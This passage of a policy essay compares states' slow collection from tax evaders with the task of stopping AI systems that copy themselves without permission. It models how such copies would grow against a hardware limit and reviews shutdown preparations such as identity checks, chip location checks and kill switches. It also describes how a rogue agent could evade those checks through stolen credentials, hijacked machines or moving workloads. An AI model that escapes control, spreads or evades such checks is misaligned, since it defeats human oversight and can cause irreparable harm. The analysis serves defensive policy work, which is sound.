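Denmark has pursued a claim almost as old with much less success. Cook Denmark, a holding company with an American owner, owes tax on interest and dividends from almost 20 years ago. The tax authority says that companies like this one misused Danish rules to pass money through other EU countries and then out of Europe. The companies say they used a legal method that Denmark had created. Denmark's Supreme Court ruled against Cook Denmark, which cannot appeal further. The company's 2025 accounts still showed DKK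 1.38 billion (about €185 million) unpaid, according to Dagens PS's *Skyldig 2,5 miljarder i skatt*.

By the time Denmark won its judgment against Cook Denmark, the company had little left to seize. Its debts exceed its assets, and although its owner is a billionaire, the owner of a company is not normally liable for its debts. Cook Denmark says it wants further talks with the authorities and may yet pay something. Ireland, by contrast, had Apple's money in an account six years before the final judgment in that case.

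A larger Danish case falls between these two. From mid-2012 to mid-2015 the tax authority refunded about DKK 12.1 billion (£1.4 billion) of dividend tax on more than 4,000 invalid applications, according to the Commercial Court's *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP and others* (2025). The people and companies involved were in London, Dubai, New York, Malaysia and elsewhere. Solicitors Journal's *Supreme Court narrows issue estoppel doctrine in Skatteforvaltningen v MCML ruling* explains that English courts do not enforce other countries' tax claims but do hear claims for money obtained by fraud. Denmark therefore had to show that the applicants had deceived it.

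The Danish tax authority's lawsuit failed in October 2025, after a 138-day trial. The judge agreed that none of the refunds was due, but found that the applications had not misled the authority in the way it alleged. Its checks had been "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent". Denmark did better in the American courts, where an appeals court confirmed in August 2026 that four investors and their pension plans owed it $476 million, according to *Investors Can't Escape Danish Tax Fraud Case, 2nd Circ. Says* (Olivo, 2026).

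According to a 2026 funding request in Folketingstidende, the record of the Danish parliament, Denmark could recover up to DKK 8.9 to 9.2 billion of a total loss of about 12.7 billion. Its legal action would cost up to 4.3 billion between 2017 and 2029. Both estimates are very uncertain, but if they are right, Denmark will be left with 4.6 to 4.9 billion after costs, a little over a third of the loss.

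Slow detection also made the original loss larger. The refunds averaged about DKK 11 million a day over three years, so noticing the scheme a month earlier would have saved roughly DKK 330 million. Each extra day added about the same loss, but if copies of an AI system make more copies, each day could add a larger loss than the day before.

### Copies that multiply during the delay

A simple model describes this kind of growth:

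N = N0 × 2^(T/d), as long as N is below K

Here N is the number of copies when the response comes, N0 the number at the start, T the response time and d the doubling time. K is the largest number of copies that the available hardware can run. The model assumes that nobody shuts down any copies before the response.

All the inputs are assumptions. The calculation starts with one copy (N0 = 1), uses a doubling time of three days, and sets K at 500,000 copies, roughly what 1% of the world's AI chips could run at 57 copies per server. Nobody has measured a doubling time outside a laboratory. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly knew of no language model that had copied itself in the wild, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*.

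After 30 days, the copies have doubled ten times, to 1,024. After 84 days, a day longer than OpenAI took to tell Services Australia about the Medicare break-in, 28 doublings would produce 268 million copies. All the AI chips in the world could run only about 48 million at the same rate, so growth must stop well before then. With K at 500,000, it stops on day 57.

| Doubling time (assumed) | Copies on day 10 | Copies on day 30 | Copies on day 84 | Day on which growth stops |
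|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,024 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 19 |
| 3 days | 10 | 1,024 | 500,000 | 57 |
| 7 days | 3 | 20 | 4,096 | 133 |

The speed of copying matters a great deal early on and much less once the hardware is full. By day 30, copies that double every day have done about 1,400 times as much work as copies that double every three days. By day 84, both have run out of hardware and are equally numerous. By then, the faster copies have done about twice as much work in total, because they have been at full strength for longer.

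The value of an early response also depends on whether the copies have reached the hardware limit, K. Acting on day 27 instead of day 30 leaves the authorities with 512 copies to find instead of 1,024, but acting on day 81 instead of day 84 leaves them with 500,000 either way. Doubling K to a million lets the copies grow for only three more days, so a tighter limit helps the authorities mainly by reducing the number of copies they eventually have to find.

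Real growth would slow down gradually. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues use a standard model from the study of infectious diseases to describe computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. If i is the share of vulnerable machines already infected and β the rate at which an infected machine reaches vulnerable ones, the infected share grows at the rate

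di/dt = β × i × (1 − i)

At first almost every vulnerable machine is uninfected, so 1 − i is close to 1 and growth is exponential. After half are infected, growth slows because the worm increasingly finds machines that already have a copy.

The number of vulnerable machines limits a worm's growth, as Code-Red and Slammer show. In July 2001, Code-Red doubled about every 37 minutes and infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. In January 2003, Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds and reached over 90% of the machines it could infect within ten minutes, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). Slammer spread about 260 times as fast as Code-Red, but fewer machines had the weakness it used. A preliminary analysis, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, counted only 75,000 victims, though there were probably considerably more.

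The kind of response also affects how much time defenders have. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, calculated how quickly defenders would have to react to limit a worm to 10% of vulnerable machines after a day. They would have less than 25 minutes if they blocked the addresses of infected machines, and almost three hours if they filtered out messages with the worm's content. Filtering allows more time because one description of the content covers every copy of the worm, while a blocklist needs a new entry for each infected machine. An AI agent might be harder to filter by content because it can vary how it breaks into each machine.

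A single round of shutdowns would not be enough either. If the authorities removed 99% of the copies and the rest kept doubling every three days, the number would fully recover in 20 days. To stop the growth, the authorities would have to remove about 21% of all copies every day, or take away what the copies need to spread, such as a weakness the machines share.

Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027*, imagines a slower version of this process. In his scenario, AI systems outside human control first appear in mid-2026, reach about 100,000 copies by November and a million by early 2027, then grow to only 1.7 million by the middle of that year. Governments cannot remove them all without shutting down most data centers, so they target the most harmful first. The scenario is an informed guess, not evidence, and none of the incidents companies disclosed in 2026 involved this kind of spread.

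### What a state can act against

States eventually collected money from firms because the firms, or the people behind them, had things they could lose. An AI company that moves lawfully still has most of those things, but few of them apply to an AI system that moves without permission.

| Feature | Multinational firm | AI company moving lawfully | AI system moving without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
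| Legal identity | A registered company, sometimes with hidden owners | The same | None of its own; its developer has one |
| Assets to seize | Buildings, stock, bank accounts | The same, and often accelerators | Perhaps cryptocurrency; the machines belong to others |
| Need for courts, banks and customers | High | High | No need for courts; may need payments and rented servers |
| People to arrest | Managers and employees | The same, though AI agents may replace some | Only human helpers, if it has any |
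| Harm | Mostly financial, sometimes deaths | Depends on the product and its users | From fraud to attacks that could cost lives |

Copyright offers an example of a lawful move. Training an AI model involves copying huge amounts of text and images, which is legal in some countries and infringes copyright in others. In *Location Is All You Need* (2025), Rättzén concludes that a developer can train a model where the copying is legal and then sell it in countries where the copying isn't. Copyright law normally covers only what happens inside a country, so customers' home countries can't apply theirs to training done abroad.

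The EU responded by applying its copyright rule to training anywhere in the world once a company offers the model on the EU market. This makes compliance a condition of doing business there, one of the powers LoPucki describes. Rättzén warns that other countries may copy the approach and subject one training run to several conflicting laws. He considers regulating what models produce instead of how they are trained.

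A state can pressure a company that needs customers in its market, but it has much less power once the company publishes its model weights. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them, even if the company later pays a fine or leaves the market. A company that fully obeys the law can therefore make a release that no authority can reverse.

A firm that replaced its employees with AI agents would have fewer people for a state to arrest, but it might still be hard to move. Inference Magazine points out that scientific research still needs specialized equipment, the practical knowledge of existing laboratories, and people to carry out experiments. Even a firm with no human workers would need an owner and a bank account.

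If an AI system moves without permission and rents its servers, both cloud providers and payment companies can cut it off. A state can also sue the developer, as California has sued OpenAI, but a judgment doesn't stop copies running on machines the developer doesn't control.

Even a company that can shut down its own machines may find it harder to stop AI agents in future. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, METR judged that agents from February and March 2026 could not have kept a large unauthorized operation running if their company had made a determined effort to stop it, but warned that this could change rapidly.

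### Which differences matter most

On one view, the most important factor is whether the harm can be repaired. Knowing an offender's identity and being able to seize its assets mostly help a state collect money afterwards. That works for unpaid tax, and in Ireland it worked even after 15 years. It also works in part for fraud and hacking, since victims can recover money and companies can rebuild their systems. But money can't bring back people who died in an attack on a hospital's computers or in an epidemic that someone started with an AI system's help. An AI company with a registered office and billions in the bank can therefore, on this view, still be more dangerous than any tax evader.

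One could object that ordinary firms cause irreparable harm too. In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Union Carbide, the American company whose Indian subsidiary owned the plant, paid a $470 million settlement in 1989. Societies accept such risks partly because managers know they could lose their company or go to prison after a disaster, so they take precautions.

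Deterrence can work even when punishment is slow. Investment International's *Danish tax authority loses £1.4bn hedge fund lawsuit in London* reports that Dubai extradited Sanjay Shah, a central figure in the Danish refund scheme, in 2023, and that a Danish court sentenced him to 12 years in prison in 2024. That was nine years after the refunds ended. An AI system has no money or career of its own to protect, and threatening to delete one copy may have little effect while other copies keep running. On this view, the main difference between firms and AI systems is that a state can't use the threat of later punishment to influence an AI system before it acts.

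Deterrence has limits with firms as well. Warren Anderson, Union Carbide's chairman at the time of the Bhopal gas leak, never stood trial in India. Deterrence would still apply to the developers of AI systems, who can be sued or prosecuted if they let one escape. They would have more reason to be careful if they expected investigators to trace the system back to them.

How much the two views differ in practice depends on how many copies it takes to do irreparable harm. If it takes M copies, the model gives the authorities

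T = d × log2(M / N0)

before that becomes possible. With one copy at the start and a doubling time of three days, they have about 30 days if the harm requires 1,000 copies. If it requires more copies than the hardware can run, the shortage of hardware prevents it. But if a single copy is enough, the formula gives zero. The authorities then have only as long as that copy needs to do the damage, and a shortage of servers elsewhere doesn't help them.

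## Can enforcement be prepared so that it acts within minutes?

Preparation could shorten the last part of a response, the shutdown itself, to minutes. A cloud company that knows in advance whose orders to accept, and has practiced carrying them out, can switch off a known account almost at once. Preparation helps much less with detecting a problem, which took longest in the incidents of 2026. It also doesn't help with machines whose owners or governments stayed out of the arrangement.

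Several authors propose that governments and companies do the slow work of reaching agreement before a crisis, so that only the execution remains when one comes. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) warn in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that without such work, governments may find it difficult to stop dangerous AI even if they want to.

American stock exchanges already use this approach. They introduced automatic trading halts after the crash of October 1987, and under the current rule a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020, without any negotiation on the day. Barnett and colleagues recommend similar "circuit breakers" for power grids, supply chains and other systems that AI might disrupt. Stock exchanges have an easier task, though, because a single published number triggers the halt, and there is no comparable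 number that shows an AI system has escaped.

The table lists the parts of a response, the delays in earlier cases, and the preparations that could shorten each one.

| Part of the response | Delay in earlier cases | Possible preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | About a week to eight months in the main incidents of 2026 | Automatic checks on what agents do |
| Learning who is behind an account abroad | Often months | Customer checks before the account opens |
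| Finding the hardware | Years for some botnets | Chips that report their location |
| Getting a valid order | A day for Anthropic's models, years where states had to agree | Powers agreed beforehand |
| Carrying it out | 3.5 to 5 hours for Anthropic's models | Practiced shutdown procedures |

### Identity checks on customers who rent accelerators

If a cloud company checks who its customers are and who owns them before renting them accelerators, it can immediately match a suspicious workload to a person or firm. Investigators then don't have to trace a chain of shell companies while the workload keeps running.

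In November 2026 the US Commerce Department made such checks part of its export controls. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around limits on chip exports by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). China is the main concern. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

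The rule works through the hardware by requiring a supplier of advanced chips covered by American export rules to get a license if it knows that a data center, anywhere in the world, will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China or another listed country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad, so a data center's operator needs permission if it later takes on such a customer. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how the data center checks its customers' ownership. If the data center refuses to provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

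The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits each operation handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. About 40 servers with eight B200s each would also reach it. At the earlier estimate of 57 agents per server, a customer could run over 2,000 agents without reaching the threshold. A larger customer can't avoid it by using several linked data centers, because the rule counts sites together if they share resources, balance workloads or replicate data.

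This rule covers only customers tied to the listed countries, so it would not apply to an AI agent that rented servers through a British shell company. Barnett and colleagues want broader checks to stop rogue AI systems from spreading. Cloud providers, financial services and freelance-work websites would verify a customer's identity, or at least that the customer is human. This would make it harder for an agent to rent servers or hire helpers. But it would not keep an agent off hijacked machines, which need no account, and an agent with a human accomplice or a stolen account could still pass the checks.

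The American rule's legal basis is uncertain for much the same reason as the order to Anthropic. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS itself had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access. The rule is already in force, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Data centers that already serve restricted customers have until 17 February, 90 days after the rule took effect, to get a license.

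### Chips that report their location

No signal can travel faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. In optical fiber, light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A server can send the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. The signal travels both ways, so the greatest possible distance over fiber is

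distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time / 2

If signals travel through fiber at 200 kilometers per millisecond, a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometers away. It can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Cables take detours and equipment adds delay, so the chip is usually closer than the limit. Radio links are faster than fiber, so a cautious inspector would assume 300 kilometers per millisecond. The chip's owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner than the signal can travel.

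An inspector using several servers in different places can narrow a chip's location to the area where all the servers' distance limits overlap. However, timing works poorly near borders. Moving a chip from Singapore to neighboring Johor would change the round-trip time by only a fraction of a millisecond.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the secret key as the main weakness. Anyone who extracts it can put it in another device near the server, then move the real chip elsewhere. The paper also describes a simpler method that could begin immediately, in which inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras. That method requires the host country to let the inspectors in.

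A register of chip locations would save time once investigators knew which machines an AI system was using, because it would show which country and operator to contact. It would also make hidden hardware harder to build up. But it can't show when a workload moves, because an AI model can move from Ireland to Brazil without any chip moving.

In 2025 Barnett and colleagues rated location tracking built into chips as "low" in readiness, meaning that it lacked a working prototype. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. NVIDIA and other companies had said that tracking was untested and might be infeasible. Software may be easier to tamper with than secure hardware, so the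 announcement doesn't show that tracking built into secure hardware works.

Congress was close to requiring some form of chip tracking. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location checks on advanced chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill would also require manufacturers to share credible information about chips diverted to restricted buyers.

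On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the bill in the annual defense package, which Congress still had to pass. Eastland describes the requirement as either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the bill became law at the end of December and kept the 180-day delay, the requirement would begin around the end of June 2027, more than two years after the bill was introduced.

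### Agreed shutdowns at data centers

An agreement on shutdowns would settle who may order a data center operator to stop a workload, how the operator checks that the order is genuine, how much it must switch off, and how quickly. Disagreement or confusion about such details caused delays in 2026. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal went unread in an Australian inbox for about 35 hours. Anthropic had to withdraw two models for all users because it couldn't tell foreign users from American ones.

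The order could come in stages. Suspending one account causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. Disconnecting a group of servers from the network prevents an AI system from sending out more copies of itself and keeps the evidence in place. Cutting the power is more certain to stop the system, but it also stops every other customer's work on those machines.

The technology is fairly simple when the AI system is confined to data centers. Barnett and colleagues give controls at the data center, such as switches that disable chips, their highest readiness rating, meaning that these controls face no technological obstacle. Legal authority is harder. In November 2026, a group of business leaders called Leadership Now Project asked for a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky AI models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The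 request suggests that the group considers existing powers insufficient, although the Commerce Department had used export rules to stop Anthropic's models in June.

Shutting down a single site could make matters worse. Any copies running elsewhere may respond by moving, much as Virtualine promised to move its customers' servers after a police request. To prevent this, authorities would need to act against all the sites at once, as they did against Avalanche. They would therefore need agreements with operators in several countries.

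### Which measures are ready

Barnett and colleagues list 35 measures for halting dangerous AI activities, and shutdown switches are only one of them. They group what governments and other authorities might need to do into three capacities: restricting the training of models, their use, and their post-training, which adapts a model after its main training.

Fifteen of the measures are highly ready, 12 need significant work and eight lack a working prototype, according to the paper's preliminary estimates from 2025. Many of the ready ones, including tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers, espionage and protecting whistleblowers, depend on people and records. Chips that enforce rules by themselves and AI systems that audit other AI systems are among the least ready, although they could respond fastest.

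The paper's appendix on emergencies begins with the problem of finding the hardware. If a rogue AI system has spread across home computers or a botnet, tracking it down could be effectively impossible, according to the appendix. It mentions shutting down parts of the electrical grid as an idea for further research, but leaves open whether this would work.

### Legal permissions checked while an agent acts

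Blycha and colleagues propose checking each act of a registered agent before it happens, which could remove the need to detect violations afterwards. Cryptography would tie machine-readable legal permissions to the agent, and the software would also apply the law in force at that moment. Suppose a company lets an agent rent servers only within the European Union. If the agent tries to rent one in Brazil, the check should fail before the server starts.

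The design also includes a "legal kill switch", the paper's term for a way to revoke an agent's authority. If every service the agent uses checks the agent's current permissions, a revocation could take effect at the agent's next request, without anyone having to find and switch off each copy first.

Blycha and colleagues argue that organizations should admit only registered agents. An unregistered copy would then have trouble opening a bank account or renting a server. But an agent could use stolen credentials that belong to a person or a registered agent, and many poorly defended machines would never run the checks. Some permissions would also be much easier to check with software than others. A spending limit is a number, but deciding whether a message is fraudulent may require facts that the software doesn't have.

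The proposal was not an established legal system in late 2026. The paper lists its basis in legislation, a formal analysis of possible attacks and practical tests among the open questions. NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, launched in September 2026, provides a related technical control without the legal part. It confines an agent to an isolated environment, and separate hardware can quarantine the agent if it tries to leave. A company can use this on its own machines without waiting for a treaty, but it doesn't restrain agents that others run without such controls.

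### Rehearsing a response

The research organization RAND has tested how officials might handle a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise, beginning in spring 2025. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts, played senior officials advising the president.

The exercise began with an attack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The participants didn't know who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

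The participants' preferred response depended on who the attacker was, and some of the responses were incompatible. They would have treated an attack by China as an act of war and prepared for further Chinese action near Taiwan. If rogue AI agents were responsible, the participants would have needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. Carrying out the wrong prepared plan can therefore cause harm. They also identified steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure. Governments could reasonably authorize these steps in advance.

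Participants in all four runs doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of connected machines. They wanted more selective options, and some suggested physical switches built into the machines. Since many robots may come from abroad, foreign manufacturers would have to cooperate too. Participants in one run wanted a separate, secure means of communication, because the AI agents might also have compromised the networks officials needed to give orders. The exercises can't show how much time such preparations would save, because the scenario fixed the week's delay in advance.

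Participants also wanted a back channel to China, set up before a crisis. In September 2026 the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Such a channel can save officials the time of finding the right counterpart. They still have to convince the other side that a warning is genuine, and the person who receives it needs the authority to act.

### What a government could do without preparation

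*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States might do alone and at short notice if an AI system had spread worldwide and threatened a catastrophe. It examines an internet shutdown, nuclear explosions in space and AI programs designed to fight the rogue system.

One way to disrupt the internet would be to attack its directory, the domain name system. Twelve organizations run the 13 root servers at the top of this directory, and nine of these organizations are headquartered in the United States. Shutting down all the root servers would make most lookups fail only after about a day, because other servers keep copies of the directory. Even then, an AI system could continue to use numerical addresses directly.

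Physical disconnection would be slower to organize but harder to evade. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 most important ones and key groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic. But satellite and private connections would remain. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system, and people would have to find and remove its copies without using the internet. Banks, emergency services and industrial controls could fail in the meantime.

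The nuclear option is meant to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer assumes that one explosion produces a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometers, would then take about 150 explosions. Buildings might protect many of the computers inside, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack on them. Programs that hunt the AI system or compete with it for computing power would be more selective, but they are speculative and might also get out of control.

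Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centers, and thinks they would be better when authorities can identify specific targets. His analysis is therefore a reason to prepare local shutdowns before an AI system spreads worldwide.

### Objections to relying on preparation

Some states may refuse to join. Barnett (2026) thinks a small number of refusals might be manageable through diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force. Tracking could become infeasible if such states hold enough untracked hardware. He considers a state's refusal reversible, the wide spread of hardware hard to reverse, and the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. A state that joins late may therefore find copies of such a model already running on its territory.

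The United States can put pressure on countries that want its chips. Under the November rule, exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a license, with an exception for American companies that report the exports. The Commerce Department may respond to countries that tolerate evasion by restricting imports or blacklisting companies. Similar pressure got tax havens to act within five days in 2009. It would probably work less well on China, which has the world's second-largest AI capacity.

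Tracking new exports also leaves out the chips already in use. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing capacity would grow tenfold in two years. If it did, and every new chip reported its location, the older chips would make up at most a tenth of capacity by then. But that tenth could still be all the capacity that existed at the start, enough to run millions of agents.

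Authorities could also shut down the wrong systems. If a cloud company automatically checked a million workloads a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would interrupt 100 legitimate workloads every day. A person could review each alert first, but that takes time, and OpenAI's staff misjudged an early alert before the Hugging Face attack. Automatically disconnecting a system from the network for a short time is easier to justify than automatically cutting the power to a site that also serves hospitals. Even a short disconnection can endanger a patient whose treatment depends on the connection.

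The power to stop computing within minutes would be attractive to a government that wanted to silence critics or help a favored company. Hackers who gained control of the shutdown system could cause the kind of damage it was meant to prevent. Participants in two of RAND's exercises raised concerns about security and civil rights. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, although they think regulation would have to be more invasive once dangerous systems are in use. Requiring two independent bodies to approve a shutdown, and a court to review it soon afterwards, would limit abuse. However, waiting for both approvals would slow the response, and the court's review could come too late for a business that a mistaken order had ruined.

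A government with the necessary powers may also be slow to use them. Lau and colleagues recount reports that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating the data center company Megaspeed for suspected chip smuggling. The case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, after NVIDIA's lawyers contacted the agents. The Commerce Department did not blacklist Megaspeed until 23 November 2026. The department says it followed proper procedure.

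Preparing enforcement can take years. In October 2023 the United States banned exports of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" based in China, but did not make clear whether the ban covered renting computing power. The government took more than three years to issue an explicit rule, even though it needed no treaty partner's consent. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS now considers such rentals to have been illegal since 2023. Claiming that an old rule already applied avoids some of the delay, but companies may reasonably object that they had no clear warning.

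An international agreement would need more consent and more technical work. Scher and Thiergart expect most of their methods to require years of research and development, although they think one security device for existing chips could be designed and tested in less than two years. Human inspectors could begin sooner if governments wanted them to. Barnett warns that governments may not be able to tell when they have waited too long, and recommends starting now with relatively inexpensive measures.
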